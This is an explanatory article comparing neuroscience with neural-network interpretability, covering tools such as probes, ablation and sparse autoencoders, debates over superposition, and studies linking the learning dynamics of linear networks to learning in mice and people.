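# Whether neuroscience and neural-network interpretability can inform each other

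## Brains and artificial networks as two kinds of black box

Neuroscience studies the cells of nervous systems, the connections between them, and how their activity gives rise to perception, thought and movement. Interpretability is a much younger field that studies how the processes inside a trained artificial neural network produce its behaviour. Such networks are the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognisers. Both fields deal with large networks that acquired their abilities by learning, and nobody designed the parts one by one. Researchers in both fields therefore measure the activity of single parts, disable some of them, and try to work out from the results what the whole network is doing.

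The connection between brains and artificial networks is older than interpretability. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, and argued that networks of such cells could perform simple calculations. They wanted to explain the nervous system, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence. Engineers have since changed artificial networks a great deal, so a finding about one kind of network may not hold for the other.

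### How an artificial network computes and learns

An artificial network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The input, say an image or a piece of text, enters as numbers, and each layer of the network turns one list into the next until the last list gives the output. A single number in this internal state is a unit. In the simplest design, the program computes a unit's value by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero:

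a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the fixed function. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relations.

The weights begin as random numbers, and at that stage the output is nonsense. Training improves them by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on an example, scores how wrong the output is (the score is the loss, L), and calculates for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

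new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, and output w times its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η at 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. After more steps, w settles near 3. Training a large model follows the same procedure with billions of weights and a vast number of examples, and nobody specifies what the units in the middle should stand for.

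A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The capital of France is", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the right answer is the token that comes next in the training text. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer-perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token's numbers separately. After training the network to predict tokens, developers usually train the same weights further, often with rewards for good answers.

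### Cells and synapses, units and weights

A biological neuron is a living cell that receives signals at synapses, often thousands of them. At a synapse, a chemical called a neurotransmitter usually carries the signal across a tiny gap from the previous cell. Many synapses sit on branches called dendrites, which do some processing of their own. When the combined input pushes the cell's voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. A unit in a typical artificial network has only a value, with no spikes, chemistry or branches. One speaker in an AIhub transcript said that models made of units and connections are more of a caricature of the neural material, and that even a single neuron is a nightmare to model correctly.

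A weight in an artificial network is like a synapse in that both set how strongly one element affects another, but the two behave differently. A weight is an exact number that can change sign during training and is usually fixed afterwards. A synapse transmits unreliably, changes strength from moment to moment, and seldom switches between exciting and inhibiting its target. Gradient descent also requires calculating exactly how each weight, however deep in the network, contributes to an error at the output, and neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent.

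The largest difference for researchers is access. A neuroscientist records a small fraction of an animal's neurons with noisy instruments and can never repeat the exact conditions. A researcher with a network's weights can read every unit, rerun the same input, copy the whole system, and undo any damage.

### What stays hidden when every weight is readable

In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) separates two claims that the phrase "black box" combines: that nobody can look inside a network, and that nobody fully understands what is there. The first is true for a customer who can only send text to a company's model and get text back, but not for anyone who has the weights. The second is true for everybody. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared interpreting a network to recovering readable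 source code from a compiled program. Every instruction in such a program is visible, but the original names and comments are gone. A trained network is harder to interpret because it never had any source code.

Researchers have a handful of standard tools for this work.

A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity. For example, a researcher could record the activity of one layer of a language model for several thousand sentences and train a probe to tell past tense from present. If the probe succeeds, the layer's activity contains information about tense, but the network may not use it.

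Ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning, means disabling part of a system to see what changes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the unit activations they were studying in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. (They use "neuron" for a unit in the middle of an MLP block, as many papers on language models do.)

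Sparse autoencoders deal with a specific nuisance. A single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated, a property known as polysemanticity. The standard explanation has been superposition: a network that needs to represent more things than it has units lets them share, so that each thing corresponds to a direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity x of the first as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Training typically minimises

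‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the price of using features. The left term rewards accuracy and the right one rewards using few features at a time. With this method Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recalls, the company then set the feature artificially high and let the public talk to the result, which kept steering conversations to the bridge.

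A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out a particular computation. Suppose a text contains "Ms Patel" and later "Ms" again. In many language models, one part tags each token with the token before it, and a later part uses these tags to find what followed "Ms" last time and copies it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for such parts and steps.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the case for the most elaborate of these tools, challenged that case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a unit in the image model InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks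 the unit detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative side of each unit, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. If that is right, researchers can study the units directly, without the second network.

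The 90 percent is a rough figure, and Cammarata presents it as one. It depends on how many weak activations the analyst counts and on what qualifies as a single job. A stronger objection is that understanding individual units doesn't amount to understanding the network. The same summary reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of a top model's internals at under 0.01 percent, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but no significant change to the big picture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many units each of 23 open models must keep active per token for its loss to rise by no more than the 2.9 percent in Tigges and colleagues. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls with model size from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.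 Accurate labels for all 286,000 would still not explain how the units interact. Henry's distinction therefore still holds, but its boundary has moved, because more of the contents may be readable than most people thought, although researchers have only begun to read them.

### Learning, activity and levels of explanation

Researchers use "dynamics" for two processes that occur on different timescales. Learning dynamics are the changes over training in a system's behaviour and in its representations, the patterns of activity that encode an input or a variable. Activity dynamics are the moment-to-moment changes in internal state while a trained system performs a task. The two are easy to separate in a language model because its weights normally stay fixed after training, so a researcher can track activity across layers and tokens without the network itself changing. They are harder to separate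 in an animal because its synapses keep changing while it works. If a cell fires less at the end of an hour than at the beginning, the animal may have learned something, or it may just be less thirsty.

Training history can explain a unit that looks senseless in the finished network. Cammarata followed one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The unit's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated without this history, which shows that the second developed from the first.

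Explanations also differ in what they explain. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a supermarket cash register. The computational level is the problem the register solves, which is addition. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding the decimal digits from the right and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation level is the physical device, which might be made of brass wheels or silicon.

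Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. A mechanical till and a phone both add, but one may use decimal and the other binary. A person and a language model may both choose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", which shows that they solve the same problem. It leaves open whether both find the subject first and then check its number, and it is no evidence that similar parts do the work. He and colleagues want every study to state the level of its main claim. In their view, interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and begun to study algorithms, but have given little attention to the computational level, "which is perhaps primary". Before hunting for the units responsible for deception in a language model, for example, a researcher would have to say what counts as lying for such a system and when to expect it. Marr similarly argued that someone who wants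 to understand bird flight should study aerodynamics before the materials of feathers.

The levels also constrain one another. A clear account of the problem narrows the search for algorithms, and knowledge of the hardware eliminates some of them. Brains and artificial networks have different hardware constraints, so they may use different methods for the same job, which is one reason to be cautious about borrowing ideas between the fields.

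### Methods, hypotheses and warnings

Researchers can carry methods, hypotheses or warnings between neuroscience and interpretability, and these require very different degrees of similarity between brains and artificial networks.

Of the things the two fields can share, methods require the least similarity between brains and networks. Suppose a laboratory has recorded a neuron over 200 trials, half of them followed by a reward, and the cell fires three more spikes on average after a reward. To test whether chance could produce this difference, the analyst shuffles the labels "reward" and "no reward" among the trials, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. If only 20 shuffles yield a difference of three or more, chance is a poor explanation. The same procedure works on a unit in a language model, even if the two systems share no mechanism, because the arithmetic doesn't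 depend on where the numbers came from. But it is valid only if the labels would be interchangeable when there is no real effect. This condition can fail for the neuron if its firing drifts and the rewards cluster late in the session, and for the model if the analyst draws 200 tokens from one paragraph and treats them as independent.

A finding about the brain gives little reason to expect the same thing in an artificial network unless the two systems share whatever produces it. For example, some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in proportion to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. A language model might contain a matching signal, but its training doesn't require one. In ordinary training, a separate program calculates the error and alters the weights, so no unit in the network has to carry the error. To justify predicting such a signal from the dopamine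 finding, the model would have to face the same problem as the animal with the same means of solving it, or have a similar learning rule operating inside the network itself.

Warnings fall somewhere in between. A warning concerns an inference that failed once, and it applies wherever people draw the same inference under similar conditions. Neuroscience's best-known example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and, as Henry remarks, still argue about what it does and why. He and his colleagues draw the lesson for interpretability that a full map of the parts and connections did not explain how the nervous system produces behaviour. The two cases differ, though, because part of the trouble with the worm was missing data. Its diagram shows which cells connect, but for the most part not how strongly or with what effect.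 A network's weights are a complete description, and anyone who has them can run the network. The warning still applies to networks because a complete description of a system can fall well short of an explanation of it.

### How much has crossed so far

People who know both fields disagree about how much AI owes neuroscience. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a call for investment signed by 27 researchers from both sides, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) present neuroscience as a long-standing and important driver of progress in AI. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the machinery behind recent achievements in AI owes surprisingly little to neuroscience. The two views are closer than they sound, since Duarte grants that many of AI's founding ideas were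 attempts to borrow from the brain.

Duarte's analysis of citations between the fields shows a connection that is real and growing, but narrow and heavy on tools. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. This fits the different demands of methods and hypotheses, since a tool can be transferred even if brains and networks are not alike. However, citations show only that someone borrowed an idea, not whether the idea is true of its new subject.

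The day after Duarte's analysis, The Transmitter published *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), in which David Sussillo explains how the two fields diverged and where they might still meet. Sussillo, one of the 27 signatories of 2022, has worked in both fields. Huggett (2023), in *FORCE learning and finding an out with David Sussillo*, introduced him as an adjunct professor at Stanford and a senior research manager at Meta Reality Labs.

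Zhonghao He and colleagues have the most detailed plan for connecting the two fields, a catalogue of neuroscience methods sorted by Marr's levels. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, has a broader scope. It includes neuroscience methods for interpretability as one route to safer AI, alongside proposals such as training AI systems on brain data or imitating the brain's architecture. Those other proposals depend much more on brains and artificial networks being alike than borrowing a method does. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, are wary of this kind of reliance. They separate artificial networks as engineering from artificial networks as scientific models of brains and behaviour, and argue that researchers in the modelling tradition often fail to follow their own arguments to their conclusions.

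Demba Ba of Harvard thinks brains and artificial networks present a similar difficulty, because neurons and artificial units both often respond to several things at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025), an essay for the university's Kempner Institute, describes sparse autoencoders that his group and its collaborators built to separate these mixed responses in brain recordings. If Cammarata's argument holds, the mixing in artificial networks is mostly ordinary generalisation, which would weaken the parallel. It wouldn't change the evidence from brain recordings, where mixed responses have been measured independently of any findings about InceptionV1. Ba worries instead that a person has to inspect and label each component the method extracts, and nothing in the recording confirms that the component is real. He suggests studying animals and artificial networks on puzzles and games,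 because their explicit mathematical rules leave fewer candidate algorithms to choose between.

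## How animals, people and networks change as they learn

Developers know the exact rule by which training changes a network's weights, so if the network is simple enough, they can calculate in advance how it will learn from start to finish. Nobody can do this for a mouse or a person. Researchers have therefore used the calculated learning curves as hypotheses about how animals and people learn, and compared them with behaviour and sometimes with brain recordings.

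### A network whose learning has an exact solution

The calculations work best for deep linear networks, which leave out the fixed function f between layers. Extra layers don't let such a network represent anything new, but they change how it learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived the equations for a network with two layers of weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, by the same authors (2018), applied them to how children acquire concepts.

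In a small example from the 2018 paper, the network receives an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties, such as "can move" or "has petals". The associations between items and properties break down into patterns, such as one that separates animals from plants and another that separates birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength, s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data.

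The equations are solvable under some assumptions. The inputs must be white, meaning that they all vary equally and none of them predicts another. The starting weights must be small and arranged so that the patterns don't interfere with one another. Each pattern then behaves like a tiny network of its own, with one weight, w₁, leading into the middle layer and one weight, w₂, leading out of it. The product a = w₁w₂ is the strength with which the network currently expresses the pattern, and training should bring it to s. For very small training steps, gradient descent on the squared error gives

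τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where τ sets the timescale. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, because a change in w₁ barely affects the output while w₂ is near zero. The product rule of calculus combines the two equations:

da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)/τ

If the weights are also balanced, which here means that w₁ and w₂ start out equal, they remain equal, and both squares are the same as a. So

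da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

A one-layer network has a single weight per pattern, b, and follows db/dt = (s − b)/τ. It learns fastest at the start, when the error is largest. The two-layer network starts slowly despite the large error, because the error is multiplied by a, which is close to zero. It speeds up as a grows, then slows down again as a approaches s.

Depth makes the network learn strong patterns before weak ones. If τ is 1 and every pattern starts at 0.01, a pattern with strength 3 reaches 90 percent of its final value in the two-layer network at about time 1.3, and a pattern with strength 1 does so at about 3.4. At time 1.3, the two-layer network has learned only 12 percent of the weaker pattern. In the one-layer network, both patterns reach 90 percent at about 2.3.

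The slow start, or plateau, lasts longer when the starting weights are smaller. For the pattern with strength 1, a takes about 1.2 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 0.1, and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If a starts at 0.0001 instead, it takes 3.5 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2. Someone who measured only the output would see little change for a long time and then fairly quick improvement, even though the learning rule stayed the same throughout.

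Plateaus occur near saddle points, where the error surface is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, like the top of a mountain pass. If both weights were exactly zero, neither would change and learning would stop. But the error, (s − w₁w₂)², falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A network with many patterns has many saddle points, including the state in which it has fully learned the strongest pattern and none of the others. A typical run passes close to several of them in turn, slowly near each one and quickly in between. According to Saxe and colleagues' 2013 analysis, these linear networks have no local minima worse than the best solution, so plateaus only delay learning.

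The deep network resembles children in the order in which it learns. When items fall into a hierarchy, broad distinctions account for more of the data than fine ones, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Children's concepts also tend to develop from broad to fine. In the theory, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens midway through training before it weakens, because the network already groups the salmon with other animals, such as the canary, but has yet to learn what distinguishes fish from birds. Children can also hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never goes through such a phase.

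These results depend on the assumptions, and real networks aren't linear. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues trained networks with a nonlinear function between the layers on the same task and got similar curves, but they warned that the similarity probably depended on the problem.

The size of the starting weights also matters. Suppose s is 1, w₁ starts at 10 and w₂ at 0. Then w₁² + w₂² stays at about 100, and a follows the one-layer curve a hundred times faster. By the time the network has learned the task, w₂ has grown to only 0.1 and w₁ has changed by less than a thousandth. The weights into the middle layer, and hence the network's internal representation of the items, are almost what they were before training. Researchers call this lazy learning. They call learning from small weights rich learning, because the network has to build the representation it uses. Both kinds of learning can produce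 perfect answers on the training examples.

### Early habits and later strategies in mice

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of these ideas in animals. The researchers trained 40 mice on a visual task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its forepaws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of water. Some trials had no patch, and in those either choice earned water half the time. The task stayed the same throughout, so any change in behaviour had to come from the animal. Thirty mice reached 70 percent accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

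In the first days the mice ignored the position of the patch, and many came to favour one side. Later, some learned to respond to both the left and the right patch, while others learned about only one. A mouse in the second group might choose "right" when it saw a patch on the right and "left" otherwise, which works because every ordinary trial has a patch on one side or the other. Both groups ended up about equally accurate.

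A mouse's bias on days 4 to 8 predicted its strategy weeks later, in the last five days of training. Mice that had favoured the right tended to learn about the right patch. Their bias then reversed, because they needed to choose left whenever the right patch was absent. A comparison of models suggested that the early bias came from chance differences in reward combined with an innate preference for one side.

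In 20 of the mice, Liebana and colleagues also measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. At first dopamine rose when the mouse got water. Over the weeks the response to water shrank and a response to the patch appeared, but only for patches that the mouse used. In one-sided mice the unused patch produced little dopamine, even on days when the mouse chose equally well for both. A signal that reflected all the available information about reward would have been similar for both patches.

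To test whether dopamine caused the learning, the researchers used light to control the cells that release it. In five mice, they suppressed release at random moments throughout training. These mice stayed near 50 percent accuracy, though they still developed side biases and got faster. In another five, which had already become one-sided, the researchers triggered dopamine after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate with the patch they relied on but had no detectable effect on trials without a patch. By contrast, extra water after wrong choices shifted choices on all kinds of trials, especially on the side the mouse didn't use.

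The researchers then built a small network that learns from reward. Its inputs are the left patch, the right patch and a constant representing everything that stays the same between trials. These feed a middle layer, which feeds two outputs that predict the reward for choosing left and for choosing right. A one-layer version produced only balanced learners, and its accuracy lacked the long initial plateau at 50 percent. With two layers, small differences grow. A simulated mouse that happens to favour the right makes many right choices, so it gets more practice linking the right patch to reward for that choice. The stronger this link is, the faster it grows. As it grows, the network predicts too much reward on trials with a right patch, which weakens the general preference for the right and makes left choices more common when the patch is absent. By then most choices are correct. The weights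 for the left patch are still tiny, and little error remains to increase them, so the simulation lingers near a saddle point that corresponds to a one-sided mouse. Simulated mice that never learned stayed close to earlier saddle points.

A two-layer network trained with a single reward prediction error (the gap between the reward received and the reward expected) also reproduced the behaviour, but it failed on the stimulation experiment. Raising its one error signal changed every association, as water did in the mice. The successful model has three errors. The first uses the total prediction and trains the first layer. The second uses only the part of the prediction that comes from the patches, and the third uses only the part that comes from the constant. Each of these two trains its own pathway in the second layer. As a result, artificial dopamine in the patch pathway affects only associations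 with patches the mouse already uses.

The behavioural data support depth, and the stimulation data support several teaching signals. The second inference is weaker than it may seem, because Liebana and colleagues gave the network separate pathways to capture the dopamine results, including the effects of stimulation. The fit also depends on the wiring. A fully connected version could not replicate the data, and a version with a fully connected patch pathway produced only balanced learners when negative weights were allowed. Nobody has measured the synapses that would correspond to the model's two layers of weights. The saddle points are a property of the model, and the argument that they also exist in the mouse is that one small model accounts for the plateau, the lasting effect of early bias and the animals that never learned.

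### Learning that continues after behaviour stops changing

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described an unusual plateau in how artificial networks learn. They trained small networks on arithmetic-like problems and held some of the problems back as a test. The networks soon got every training problem right but did badly on the test. After many more passes through the same training data, they abruptly began to solve the test problems too. This delayed improvement is called grokking. There are several competing explanations, but much recent theory treats it as a late change from lazy to rich learning. The network first fits its examples with the representation it started with, and only later builds one that captures the rule.

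In *Do Mice Grok?* (2024), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in the brain. They reanalysed recordings that Alice Berners-Lee and colleagues had published the year before. Four mice had learned to tell one target smell from hundreds of others, licking to the right for the target and to the left for anything else. The mice mastered the task in about eight days, and the experimenters kept training them for another 18. During those extra days, electrodes recorded roughly 15 neurons a day in each mouse's piriform cortex, which processes smell.

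The mice's accuracy was already close to its maximum, so it hardly changed during the extra training, but their neural activity did change. A decoder trained on each day's recordings became better at telling target trials from the rest. Kumar and colleagues also measured the margin, which is the distance between the decoder's dividing line and the trials closest to it. Because single trials are noisy, they averaged over the closest 1 percent and, separately, the closest 5 percent. Both averages grew. A wider margin could help mice with unfamiliar smells that resemble the target, and Berners-Lee and colleagues had found that mice with more of the extra training tended to do better on such smells.

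To show how this could work, Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on simulated smells. Its training error levelled off at around pass 1,000, but its accuracy on difficult new smells rose abruptly between passes 1,000 and 9,000, as the margin between target and non-target smells kept growing. They suggest that the same process could explain the overtraining reversal effect, seen in some experiments, in which animals that keep practising a task after mastering it adapt faster when the experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded choices. If the extra practice improves the animal's representation, the animal needs to change only how it uses that representation. Psychologists disagree about how general the effect is.

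This is weak evidence that mice grok. The original experimenters didn't test the difficult smells until the extra training was over, so nobody knows whether the mice suddenly became able to handle them or could all along. There are also no recordings from the first eight days, which rules out comparing early learning with late. The electrodes picked up different neurons on different days, and estimates from only about 15 neurons are noisy. In one mouse, the separation between target and non-target activity decreased slightly by one measure. In another, the decoder's accuracy fell far below chance in the last few days, which Kumar and colleagues excluded. The smells they compared also required licks to opposite sides, and they used activity from the last half second of the response period, so some of the growing difference might reflect licking instead of smell.

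A reanalysis also gives the researcher many choices after the data are in, such as which days to drop and how to define the margin. Kumar and colleagues call their findings suggestive and describe an experiment to test them. It would use several target smells, record hundreds of neurons from the start of training, and include a few difficult test smells every day. Grokking would appear as a jump in test performance after training performance had levelled off.

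### When a new task overwrites an old one

Experiments with people allow larger samples and more careful designs, although the researcher usually sees only behaviour. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 people where imaginary plants grow on a ring-shaped planet in summer and in winter. Task A had six plants, and the angle from summer location to winter location was the same for all of them, for example 120 degrees clockwise. Task B had six new plants. Its angle was the same as in task A for one group, shifted by 30 degrees for another ("Near") and shifted by 180 degrees for a third ("Far"). Everyone then returned to task A. For each person, the researchers trained a two-layer linear network on the same sequence of trials.

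The Near networks learned task B quickly, since most of what they knew still applied. But when they returned to task A, they had lost its original angle and used task B's instead. The Far networks learned task B more slowly, after a plateau, and retained task A. The activity in the middle layer explains the difference. Each task occupies a plane in the space of possible activity, and the angle between two planes shows how much they overlap. In the Near networks the angle was 0 degrees, so the tasks shared one plane. Training on task B altered the weights that turn positions in that plane into answers, which also changed the answers for task A, even though no plant from task A had appeared. In the Far networks the angle was 90 degrees, and learning task B did not disturb task A's plane.

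People showed the same trend. The Near group benefited more from what they had learned in task A, and were more likely to misapply task B's angle afterwards. But only 47.5 percent of those in the Near group who had learned task B used its angle when they returned to task A. Holton and colleagues call these people lumpers, and call the rest, who went back to task A's angle, splitters. The lumpers were better at working out the winter location of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback (81 percent accuracy against 69). The splitters better remembered individual summer locations (67 percent against 60) and whether a plant had first appeared in task A or task B (90 percent against 76).

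Rich and lazy networks reproduced this division. After training in the Near condition, rich networks always applied the new angle to the old plants, while lazy networks did so with a probability of about 0.2. Lazy networks generalised worse but were a little better at the summer locations early in training. Changing only the size of the starting weights accounted for several differences between people, which is better evidence than a match on a single curve. Holton and colleagues also simulated other known remedies for forgetting, such as replaying old examples. The splitters resembled the lazy networks most, because both avoided forgetting but generalised poorly.

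Still, nobody recorded the participants' brains in this study, so the claim that lumpers merged the two tasks internally is an inference from their answers. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) adds some evidence from brains, reporting interference in both people and a network when two tasks had similar but not identical dimensions. Other human results are harder to reproduce by training a network in the ordinary way. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) reanalyses an experiment in which people practised two ways of sorting pictures of trees. Those who practised one way at a time did better on a later mixed test than those who practised both in random order. To reproduce people's errors, the researchers gave a network a task signal that fades slowly and a rule that strengthens connections between parts that are active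 together.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why people often learn better when simple cases come before exceptions. In the study, 207 people classified cartoon bugs as good or bad. One feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. All participants saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but the order differed. In the final test, 65 percent of those who started with the simple cases followed the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44 percent of those who saw a random mixture and 19 percent of those who started with more exceptions. For networks trained on the same sequences, the figures were 51, 41 and 29 percent.

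The explanation of Rubruck and colleagues begins with the preference for strong patterns. A network that starts from small weights learns the one-feature rule first and compresses its representation to fit, so the features needed for the exceptions hardly register. Gradually adding exceptions then helps the network to expand the representation again. They measured this with the participation ratio, a count of how many dimensions the activity effectively uses:

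PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates. Networks that started with simple cases ended with an average ratio of 2.37, compared with 2.27 for networks trained in random order. The gap is small, but networks with higher ratios also tended to do better on the exceptions.

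If starting with simple cases helps learners escape an overly simple representation, it should help most when they begin with one. A second experiment, with 1,027 people, tested this prediction. Participants first practised on different bugs, some with a one-feature rule and others with a rule that combined two features. Then everyone learned the rule with exceptions. Starting with simple cases raised the share who mastered both rule and exceptions by the final block from 42 to 79 percent after one-feature practice, but only from 51 to 73 percent after two-feature practice. In the networks, too, the benefit was larger after one-feature practice.

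Rubruck and colleagues then repeated the networks' training with the weights into the middle layer frozen, so the internal representation could not change. The type of earlier practice no longer mattered, which supports their account of this effect. But these networks still did about 11 percentage points better on exceptions when simple cases came first. Expanding the representation therefore can't be the only reason the order helps.

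The networks also agree with people partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, amount of noise and rate of random lapses to match average human accuracy in the first experiment. The second experiment is a better test because they kept the same learning rate and noise. For people, the evidence of compression comes from reaction times. The random-order group at first responded to exceptions as quickly as to other bugs, but was slower on exceptions from the third block on, as would happen if people began to treat them differently. Starting with simple cases improved people's performance on both ordinary bugs and exceptions, but made the networks slightly worse on ordinary bugs.

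### Similar performance from different processes

Animals and artificial learners can also reach similar scores in different ways. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, put eight mice in an arena with obstacles, water at the far side and a robot that chased them and blew air at them. They trained reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, in a simulation of the same arena. The mice reached the water without getting caught in 86 percent of runs and the agents in about 80 percent. But the mice waited near the entrance, kept to the walls and visited 77 percent of the arena, while the agents took direct routes and visited 21 percent. The places they visited overlapped by only 20.9 percent. The mice avoided the robot after one blast of air, while the agents needed several.

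Part of this gap may reflect different goals rather than different ways of learning. Han and colleagues gave simulated agents one point for reaching the water and took one away for a blast of air. A real mouse has an evolved fear of predators and may dislike a blast of air much more than it likes a drop of water. When the researchers made bad experiences count far more in training and added a penalty for uncertainty, the overlap rose to 86.1 percent. They made these changes to get the agents to behave more like mice, so the higher overlap is not evidence that mice learn by the same method.

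A network's initial weights can change how it learns even if the learning rule stays the same. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution with networks that had to learn a set of items and properties like the one in Saxe and colleagues' theory. In every generation they trained each network briefly, picked the best performers, and made the next generation from slightly altered copies of the weights those networks had before training. Because the offspring inherited no learned weights, this selected for the ability to learn. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data to master the task, while a network that hadn't evolved needed 1,597. The evolved network also no longer learned broad categories before fine ones.

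That result limits how far the theory of small random weights applies to brains, because no animal starts from random connections. Either the broad-to-fine order in which children learn has some other source, or evolution left enough of the starting state unspecified for the theory to hold approximately, and simulations of small networks can't show which is true.

The training method also affects a network's activity dynamics. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network at each moment, to judge one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. Some networks learned from rewards for good choices, and others with the same design learned from the correct answers. Both kinds could become highly accurate. But when the researchers held the input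 constant, the networks trained on correct answers nearly always settled into a steady state, while those trained with rewards often went into a lasting oscillation, especially when the signal was ambiguous.

A similar learning curve is therefore poor evidence for a similar mechanism. Learning in a two-layer linear network follows the logistic equation, which ecologists use for a population growing in a limited habitat. Anything that grows in proportion to its current size and to the room left will trace the same S-shaped curve. Averages can also mislead. If ten mice each improve suddenly but on different days, the group's average rises smoothly even though no mouse learned that way. The comparison is more convincing when a model also predicts the order of learning, the kinds of mistakes along the way and the effect of an intervention. Liebana and colleagues come closest to this because they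 had individual learning curves, dopamine recordings and stimulation in the same task.

Comparing people with networks can be worthwhile even if they don't share a mechanism. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues for comparing human and artificial learning by the problems they solve and the general form of the learning, such as gradual correction by feedback, without assuming that brains contain anything like a particular kind of network. Rothschild grants that AI systems learn from far more data than any person encounters and use algorithms with no known biological counterpart. On this view, Holton and colleagues have found a trade-off that any learner faces if it reuses what it knows for a similar task. People could face this trade-off even if their brains do nothing like gradient descent.

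### Measuring what behaviour hides during training

The measurements used in this work may be its most useful contribution to interpretability. Developers usually follow a language model's training through its loss and its test scores. Once a model answers nearly every question in a test correctly, they can't tell from the score whether it is still changing. To track changes inside the model, researchers can use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. They can give each checkpoint the same inputs and measure the participation ratio, the margin between two kinds of activity, or the angle between the planes used for two tasks.

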